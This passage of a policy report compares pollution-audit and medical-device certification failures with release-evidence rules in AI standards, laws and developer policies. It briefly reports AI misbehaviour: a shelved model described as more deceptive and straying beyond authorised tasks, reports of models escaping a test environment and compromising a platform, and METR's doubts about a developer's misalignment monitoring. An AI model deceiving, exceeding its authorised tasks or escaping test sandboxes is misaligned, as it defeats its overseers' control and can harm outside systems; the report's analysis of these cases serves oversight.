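| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| What was the fee? | Whatever the two agreed | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. In the second, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
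| Who checked the readings? | Usually nobody | Engineering colleges, which made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of readings |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

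Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since the audits still had more readings just below the limit than the colleges' measurements did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system. Since the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the reform didn't work only by attracting more honest firms.

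About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system were also polluting less than those under the usual system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average reduction is somewhat uncertain because a few plants under the usual system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

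The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The worst polluters polluted less but mostly stayed over the limit, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above it. Those penalties included cutting off a plant's water or electricity, which happened to about one plant in ten at least once in the year before the study.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants can choose their auditors, the auditors have a reason to build a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally repeats their readings.

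### The PIP breast implants

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows that a company with a certified quality system can still make a fraudulent product. European law required PIP to have a notified body, an organisation that a government designates to assess manufacturers of medical devices. PIP appointed a company in the German certification group TÜV Rheinland. That company approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007.

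From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unapproved silicone gel, which French health inspectors discovered in March 2010. The gel could irritate tissue and the implants could rupture early, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, and its founder later received a four-year prison sentence, according to the German broadcaster DW.

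In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland emphasises that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. PIP gave its auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and hid evidence of the unapproved one. French criminal courts found that the certifier was a victim of the fraud. The civil courts had to decide instead whether a careful auditor would have noticed it.

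A German appeal court thought TÜV Rheinland had done enough. It considered regular announced inspections sufficient when there were no grounds for suspicion, and held that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. The case then went to Germany's highest civil court, which asked the EU's top court to interpret the law.

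The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work serves to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to national law to determine when a notified body must pay compensation.

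In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable in the case, six years after the same court had found no fault. The evidence was in records the auditors could access. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. The company deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but didn't falsify the figures for the approved gel. The auditors had checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

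France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duty of vigilance. The mismatch between the amount of gel and the number of implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking the gel's supplier about quantities would also have exposed it.

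However, the Cour de cassation overturned the award of damages. The appeal court had held the certifier responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could have noticed the mismatch only in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to an appeal court in Lyon.

### What carries over to AI developers?

Decoupling is probably the finding that applies best to AI, because it depends on why companies want certificates rather than on what they make, and AI developers also want certificates to reassure customers. ISO/IEC 42001 lets developers write their own risk criteria and test plans, so they can satisfy much of it through documentation, with little change to their releases. The research on ISO 14001 suggests that a customer should ask how a developer applied its procedures to recent releases, as well as whether it is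 certified.

AI certifiers also have the auditors' conflict of interest, because the developer chooses and pays its certification body, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. Impartiality rules and accreditation may make certifiers more careful, but Gujarat also had sensible rules on paper, and they didn't prevent false reports. The 29% figure should not be applied to AI certificates, because it comes from a market where an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI auditors are too lenient.

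Repeating the auditors' measurements would be harder with AI systems. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, usually within weeks, and compared the results with a legal limit. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't have to test the system, so they often produce no measurements to repeat. Someone could instead repeat the developer's own tests. For the insurer, an outside laboratory would need version 3.2 of the assistant, the same policy wordings and a comparable sample of past claims. A small difference between the two sets of results would not be evidence of dishonesty, because results vary by chance. If the true rate of wrong refusals is 0.1%, a test of 2,000 answers produces two errors on average, but about one test in seven produces none and about one in three produces at least three.

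Repeated tests could expose invented results, but not a lenient limit. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, Alder could choose its own limits. If it allowed up to 10% of payments to go to the wrong account, an agent that sent 5% to the wrong account would pass an honest test.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that received the audit reports and could shut a plant down. Reports on an AI management system go to the developer and its certifier, and the certifier's main sanction is to withhold or withdraw the certificate. More honest reports might therefore change little unless customers or regulators see and act on them.

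The courts' rulings on PIP don't apply directly to AI certificates, because they concern duties under medical-device law, but the practical lesson transfers more easily. PIP's auditors needed to compare the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made. An AI auditor can similarly compare the tests a developer reports with its computing bills. If the insurer reports 24 full tests but its computing records show only 22, the auditor has reason to look further. Asking for such records without notice would also leave staff less time to fill gaps.

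Researchers can't yet repeat the ISO 14001 studies for AI. Potoski and Prakash could compare thousands of facilities because their emissions can be measured in the same units. With AI, one insurer may count every wrong refusal while another counts only those that customers challenge, and neither has to publish the figure. Until developers count the same errors in the same way, those that keep better records could appear to perform worse in a comparison of certified and uncertified developers.

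## What release evidence do laws and developers' own policies demand?

Some laws are more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework about the evidence needed for a release. The European Union's AI Act requires signed test reports for the version a company puts on the market. California requires developers of the most capable models to publish a report with each new one. Several developers have also written their own rules about when they will hold a model back. But hardly any of these texts sets a pass mark.

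### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The Act's most detailed evidence rules apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its purpose is on a list (Annex III). The list includes recruitment and credit scoring, as Dhiman notes, and setting premiums for life and health insurance. It doesn't include answering questions about flood damage, so the insurer's claims assistant probably isn't high-risk. Alder's payment agent probably isn't either. But if the insurer also built a tool to calculate health insurance premiums, that tool's purpose would be on the list.

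Before releasing the tool, the insurer would need technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV. The documentation must identify the version and how it relates to earlier ones, describe the test data and metrics, and include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". It would give the colleague who reviewed version 3.2 of the claims assistant the day before its release much of what she wanted.

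Article 9 requires the insurer to test the tool before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The insurer therefore couldn't measure the error rate first and then set a limit just above it, a practice that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework prohibits. The insurer would still choose the limit itself, but a national authority that examined the file and disagreed could order it to correct or withdraw the tool, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could not.

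The Act also requires a quality management system, with written procedures for testing before, during and after development. Finally, the insurer must complete a conformity assessment, a check of the quality management system and the technical documentation against the Act. For most purposes in Annex III, including insurance pricing, the company does this check itself. A notified body, the kind of organisation that approved PIP's quality system, must assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests of a biometric system, it must run its own.

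A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Retraining the premium tool on newer data might not count as a substantial modification if the insurer had planned the change and covered it in the original assessment. The insurer must keep the documentation for ten years and provide it to the authorities on request during that time. The public sees little more than an entry in an EU database.

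None of this binds the insurer yet. The rules for Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards as one reason. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The regulation also simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

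### Why Europe wrote another management-system standard

If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission must request the standard and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

CEN approved the ISO/IEC text as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on 13 March 2026 "without any modification". National standards bodies must adopt it because it is now a European standard, but it isn't a harmonised one. Harmonised standards have an annex that matches their clauses to the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 has no such annex, so it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. According to Smith's commentary, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC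 42001 wasn't fully aligned with the Act. Europe wrote prEN 18286 instead.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, explained the mismatch in 2024 in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. International standards also often focus on the organisation, while the Act regulates products, so a company can manage its AI work well enough to meet its own objectives and still sell a system that harms people.

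The JRC's point about objectives applies only partly to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires an impact assessment, but the company weighs it against its own risk criteria. The JRC's point about products applies more fully, because a certificate covers only the management system.

The JRC also wanted requirements precise enough to verify. A document that contains only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity. That would exclude the NIST framework and most of the detail on testing in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001. The JRC accepted that a general standard may not be able to set an accuracy threshold for every kind of system, so it proposed that standards require companies to show that the metrics and thresholds they chose are appropriate. Under such a rule, Alder would have to justify its 10% limit on wrong payments, not just document it.

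The European alternative is EN 18286, a quality-management standard for providers of AI systems. The draft, prEN 18286 (CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), describes quality as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. A well-documented but lenient plan could therefore do well under ISO/IEC 42001 but fail under EN 18286.

BSI (2026) made a similar comparison in slides prepared in July. Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, requires verification and validation for each AI system, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the process and lets the company select or exclude controls. The Act also requires a compliance strategy that covers conformity assessment, for which BSI found no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO 9001.

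CEN's draft is also clearer about timing. A system must comply when the company places it on the market or puts it into service, and the draft's examples include a company that builds a system for internal use. If the insurer gave the premium tool to its own staff first, it couldn't call that a pilot and postpone the evidence, a point that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves uncertain.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. Unlike EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, EN 18286 therefore gives a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements it covers, which mostly concern quality management. Even with an exemplary quality management system, the insurer would still have to show by other means that the premium tool is accurate enough, because the other standards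 the Commission requested were still under development in October.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of its work. EN 18286 has a draft annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and Smith mentions notes for companies that already use the international standard. These companies would still need to add anything the Act requires that they had excluded from their statement of applicability.

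### The model report in the EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model that the insurer's assistant runs on. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them.

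A developer that signed this chapter must write a model report before placing a model on the market and give it to the AI Office by the time of release. The developer may submit the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests. These samples let the AI Office judge some of the model's answers directly, which scores alone wouldn't allow.

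The report must also include the developer's reasons for going ahead: a detailed justification of why the remaining risks are acceptable, a description of the safety margin, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is closer to a record of the release decision than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. NIST's Manage 1.1 calls for a determination on whether to proceed, but not for the reasoning behind it.

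The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk here too. The code requires it to define risk levels in advance, describe them in its safety framework, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The AI Office can question the criteria, but an outside customer will often see only a summary, and sometimes nothing.

The code is also more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about who does what. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of these choices to the developer.

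Signing the code doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, only the standards have that legal effect. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

### What California and New York make public

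California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety information. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover the insurer, but it may cover the supplier of the insurer's language model.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. It must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, so ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework could both appear in it, though the law requires neither.

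Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still release the model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain the redactions.

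SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must assess this risk, but the law doesn't say how likely such an incident must be before they have to hold a model back. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as when the developer breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. A developer with a vague framework is less exposed to these fines than one with precise commitments, and audits against ISO/IEC 42001 have the same weakness.

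The law addresses internal use more than most do. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public doesn't receive these summaries, and the law doesn't require the developer to complete an assessment before each internal release.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same approach and applies from 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts are used to interpreting "unreasonable", even though it isn't a numerical threshold, and a developer couldn't have met that standard just by publishing a framework. The version that legislators later agreed with the governor dropped the prohibition but kept the duties to publish a framework and report incidents.

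### Laws that reward use of the NIST framework

Texas instead uses the NIST framework as part of a legal defence. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain deliberate uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would be an obvious candidate for such a framework.

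The defence doesn't require any evidence by the day of release. A company needs evidence only if the state's attorney general brings a case, perhaps years later, and would then have to reconstruct what it had done. It's also unclear what "substantially" means for a document made up of suggested actions, and the company and the attorney general could reasonably disagree about how many are enough. Dated records of which actions the company chose, and why, would probably help more than a general statement that it uses the profile.

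Colorado's original AI act of 2024 recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026, according to Dhiman. A company that adopted either document for that defence can no longer rely on the 2024 act and has to look to its replacement.

### What bank examiners look for

In November 2026, the US federal regulator of national banks gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. The framework mainly covers generative AI and AI agents, and its 16 components include testing, documentation, internal audit and outside suppliers.

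Under the framework, a system's risk depends on what a failure would cause, how much the bank lets the system do by itself, and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can start payments could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. If a bank bought Alder's agent, an examiner would have good reason to ask about the 30 invoices.

The framework doesn't set a minimum number of invoices, though. It is guidance for examiners and mostly describes what "may" be appropriate, such as more independent validation when the consequences are serious. It also doesn't require a bank to define a separate risk appetite for AI, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires AI risk criteria. Banks are supposed to manage AI risks along with their other risks.

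The framework's strength is that examiners supervise banks continuously and can see internal files, so they don't depend on a certificate or a published summary. But it doesn't tie their work to a release, so they may first look at an agent long after the bank has started using it.

### Developers' own rules

The companies that build the most capable models also have written release policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation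 to the company's leaders, who decide.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, the company similarly prepares a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. The safety case is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before general release. For some capabilities, the same applies to large-scale internal use.

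These thresholds describe what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a known biological weapon, and they determine when safeguards become necessary. They don't limit how often those safeguards may fail, so OpenAI's reviewers still have to decide what "sufficiently" means. The insurer would have a comparable rule if it required human review for any assistant able to reject claims but didn't limit how many wrong rejections the reviewers may miss.

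Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and now relies heavily on risk reports, which it publishes every few months. Earlier versions promised to hold a model back if the safeguards for its capability level weren't ready. The new policy turned some of those promises into recommendations for the whole industry. A periodic report can cover several models and how they interact with the company's internal systems, which a report on one release might miss. But it describes the risk on one date, and a model released a month later may need a new argument.

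A developer can change or waive rules like these because it wrote them. California's SB 53 makes that somewhat harder by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish their reasons for any material change.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's risk report

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

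The case is good evidence that a developer's own release criteria can stop a release, even an expensive one that is already scheduled. Outsiders can learn little else about the criteria from it, because the reports give no error rate, limit or number of tests. Outsiders can't tell from these reports whether the model narrowly missed the standard or failed it badly, or whether OpenAI applied the same standard when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

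Most of the laws above wouldn't have produced a record of the decision either. A developer must produce a transparency report for California when it deploys a model, and a model report for the AI Office when it places one on the market. If it decides against release, it doesn't have to produce either. ISO/IEC 42001 does require a developer to keep the results of all its risk assessments, including those for versions it never released, but those results stay inside the company unless an auditor asks for them.

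Anthropic's risk report gave outsiders more to examine. The company claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

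The argument that a model is safe because of what it can't do gets weaker with each more capable version, and Anthropic would have to make it again for the next release. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Alder's clean test on 30 invoices has the same problem on a smaller scale.

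METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It therefore matters who sees the evidence, as well as whether it exists. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the public even less information than the published report.

The table compares what each text requires or recommends at release.

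| Text | What should exist | By when | Who sees it | Is there a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments, and approval of residual risks. Test and deployment records if the developer selected those controls | Partly before deployment, partly at planned intervals | The developer, and auditors who sample its records | The developer's own |
| NIST framework | Documented risk tolerances, test results and residual risks, and a determination on whether to proceed | Mostly before deployment, but voluntary | Whoever the developer chooses, though customers and users should learn of residual risks | The developer's own |
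| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation with signed test reports, a quality management system and a conformity assessment | Before release, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities on request, and sometimes a notified body | The developer's own, set before testing and open to challenge by authorities |
| EU code of practice | A model report with reasons for proceeding | By release, with a short extension in some cases | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The developer's own, set in advance |
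| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a transparency report | By deployment | The public, with redactions | The developer's own |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | By deployment, from January 2027 | The public, with redactions | The developer's own |
| Texas's defence | An internal review, and substantial compliance with a recognised framework | When the company needs the defence | The attorney general or a court | None |
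| Bank examiners' framework | Evidence that controls suit the consequences of failure | No fixed time | Examiners | None |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies | Capability assessments and evidence that safeguards are sufficient | Before release, and sometimes before internal use | Internal reviewers, and the public in part | Published for capabilities, but not for how often safeguards may fail |
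| Anthropic's policy | A risk report | Every few months | The public in part, and outside reviewers such as METR | The developer's own |

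## Should the standards specify release evidence, and which documents could do it?

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework could both specify the same kind of record before each release, though neither could sensibly set one failure limit for every AI system. The arguments for letting developers decide what evidence to produce mostly concern fixed numerical requirements, and are much weaker against a rule that a developer must state which version it tested, on how many cases, and who approved the result. Several existing documents and drafts could supply the details, but none is binding on a developer seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

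### The case for leaving evidence to the developer

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature", and the European edition has the same wording (ISO/IEC, 2026). Both a two-person company with a recipe chatbot and the insurer with its claims assistant can therefore seek certification. A minimum of 3,000 test cases would be far too high for the chatbot and might be too low for the claims assistant.

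Acceptable risk also depends on what people use a system for. One wrong answer in 1,000 is tolerable for recipes but perhaps not for summaries of patients' allergies. NIST takes this view of risk tolerance in its framework and has since applied similar thinking to tests. Its draft AI 200-2, published in August 2026, describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

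Thresholds can also go out of date before a committee agrees on them. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which covers the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, puts a document on testing systems that keep learning during use at least five years away. A threshold chosen at the start of that project would be based on models that few people still used by the end.

Developers can also optimise for a fixed test. If a standard included 2,000 sample claims, the insurer's engineers could tune the assistant until it answered all of them correctly, and customers with other claims might be no better off. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme tries to prevent this by testing models on data that developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that the launch followed reports of OpenAI models escaping a test environment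 and compromising the Hugging Face platform. A model's own behaviour can therefore undermine a test too.

In 2024 SIIA, a US trade group for software companies, commented on NIST's draft advice about the misuse of powerful models. It feared that lawmakers would turn voluntary recommendations into regulation without considering how hard they are to carry out. It also asked NIST to consider how attackers might use some of the recommended practices, such as disclosing detailed information about a model's safeguards. NIST later issued a second draft, which its *Guidelines* (2024) lists as open for comment until March 2025.

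### The case for specifying it

Under both documents, the company that profits from a launch also decides what counts as passing. Alder could allow 10% of its payments to go to the wrong account and still document everything properly. *AI Deployment Authorisation* objects to the missing thresholds for a similar reason, and the Joint Research Centre made a related criticism of standards built around an organisation's own objectives. Auditors are a limited safeguard because the developer pays them.

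Outsiders also can't compare two certified developers. A customer choosing between Alder and Birch would see two certificates for the same standard and couldn't tell from them that one company ran 30 trials and the other 3,000.

Civil society groups have asked NIST for firmer rules. EPIC (2026) joined 17 other organisations in commenting on NIST's draft guidance about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The groups wanted the guidance to make civil rights principles explicit requirements, and they wanted benchmarks for particular fields such as housing and lending. A general language test wouldn't show whether a lender's assistant gives worse advice to applicants from one ethnic group.

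In a list of open questions about measurement, NIST notes that developers and researchers report some benchmark results without error bars and that many of their evaluations lack a relevant human or other non-AI baseline. A standard could require error bars and baselines without setting a pass mark.

### How well do the arguments hold up?

Organisations vary, which is a good reason not to set a universal number but a weak reason not to require records. The recipe company can take five minutes to write down its version number and how many questions it tried. An outside reviewer would cost it far more, so a standard could require one only for systems that can do serious harm.

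How quickly a threshold becomes outdated depends on what it measures. A benchmark score can lose its meaning within months as models improve. A limit on harm lasts longer, because a claimant who never receives a payout loses the same amount whichever model gave the wrong answer. The temperature limit for a kettle's handle lasts for the same reason, since the temperature that burns skin doesn't depend on the kettle's design.

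A developer can optimise for a test at least as easily when it writes the test itself. Alder knew its 30 invoices better than any outsider could. Blind data keep the test common to all developers while hiding the questions from them, but someone has to pay for a steady supply of new questions. NIST's programme also covers only selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), so it won't measure how often the insurer's assistant wrongly denies cover.

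The best argument against a universal threshold is that risk depends on use. The civil society groups seem to accept this, since they want separate benchmarks for separate fields. The main disagreement is about who should set the limit for each use.

A standards committee wouldn't necessarily be neutral. SC 42 has more than 800 experts, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists involving consumers and societal groups among the challenges it had to work on. If most of the people drafting a limit worked for developers, the limit could be lenient, and every developer that met it could cite it in its own defence. A limit can also discourage further improvement, because an insurer that could reduce its wrong refusals to 0.02% has less reason to do so if the standard allows 0.1%.

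A common limit would not be enough for a fair comparison either. Two insurers could both report an error rate of 0.1%, even if one tested on simple questions about flood cover and the other on disputed claims. Customers would need to know how each company tested before they could compare the figures.

### Fixing the form but not the threshold

A compromise is to require the same information in every release record but let the developer, or the rules of its sector, set the limit. The Joint Research Centre's proposal that companies justify their chosen thresholds is a step toward this, as are the signed test reports in the AI Act. The table shows a possible release record for Alder's payment agent.

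| Required field | Alder's entry | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Agent 1.4, with the model and settings | Whether the result applies to the agent on sale |
| Method | Old invoices, with no attempts at fraud | How far the test resembled real work |
| Sample | 30 different invoices, one run each, no wrong payments | How small the test was |
| Uncertainty | Up to 9.5% of payments could go wrong, with 95% confidence | What a clean result fails to rule out |
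| Limit, and date set | 10%, set two days after the test | That Alder chose the limit after seeing the result |
| Independent reviewer | None | That only the builders checked the work |
| Decision | Release, signed by the head of sales | Who accepted the risk |

Alder could still release the agent, since the form allows a 10% limit. But a customer who compared this record with Birch's would readily choose Birch.

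The sample field has to distinguish repeated trials from different ones. Suppose Birch had run 30 invoices 100 times each. A rule of thumb from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials to which its test is roughly equivalent:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of runs per invoice, and *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one invoice are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.5, Birch's 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 59 independent trials, and its upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Birch cannot estimate *ρ* from a test without failures, so it would have to assume a value and state that assumption in the record.

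NIST's report AI 800-3 uses statistical models that can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the AI models answering them. NIST tried these methods on results from 22 large language models on three benchmarks and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A standard could require developers to name the technique they used without prescribing one.

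A fixed form helps with comparison only if outsiders can see the record. SIIA's point about attackers is a reason to withhold some details of safeguards, but it hardly applies to the number of trials or the date of a limit. NIST has drafted templates for documents that developers publish about their data and models, as part of its "zero drafts" project, which prepares early texts to speed up the writing of standards. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes the templates as a way to make such documents more consistent and comparable. The comment period ended on 16 September 2026. The templates could become a common form if a standards body adopted them, but the documents would describe a model in general and wouldn't record a specific decision to release it.

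### Documents that could supply the details

Several documents already cover parts of the record:

| Document | Status | What it could add at release | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Published May 2025, as guidance | An approved assessment of the effects on people | Whether those effects should stop a release |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Published December 2023 | Defined processes for each stage of a system's life | What the tests must show |
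| ISO/IEC 42119 | Part 2 available, several other parts planned | Test methods | Limits on failure |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026 | Rules for running and reporting benchmarks | Whether a score is good enough |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft of 24 November 2026 | A comparison of people with and without AI | How much difference is acceptable |

The approval step in ISO/IEC 42005 looks like the most direct addition, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but doesn't require anyone to approve it. Approving the assessment wouldn't approve the release, though, since a manager could rightly sign an excellent assessment that predicts serious harm. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which uses the draft of the guidance, matches the approval process to the NIST category on accountability. It has no match for the category on choosing suitable methods and metrics,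 or for any of the four Manage categories, including the one that covers whether to proceed. A developer that followed ISO/IEC 42005 would therefore need to add its test results and a separate release decision.

ISO/IEC 5338 describes what people do at each stage of an AI system's life. According to AI Standards Hub's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), it adapts two older standards for systems and software engineering, and organisations can also use it when they buy AI systems. The older standards include configuration management, which means tracking the components in each version. That would help the insurer show that its test results belong to version 3.2 and not to version 3.1, which has a different model, although a well-run process can still produce a test that is too small.

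The ISO/IEC 42119 series should eventually contain much more about the tests themselves. In September 2025 the subcommittee planned to work within three years on an introduction and on a part about testing machine-learning systems that don't keep learning during use. That part would suit the insurer's assistant, which changes only when engineers retrain it or replace its model. Parts on systems that keep learning, on testing tools and on benchmarks were further off. A developer that wants a complete set of international test standards will have to wait, possibly into the 2030s.

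### Benchmarks and uplift studies

NIST's guidance may be ready sooner. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft for technical staff who test language models and AI agents. The draft covers choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, but NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

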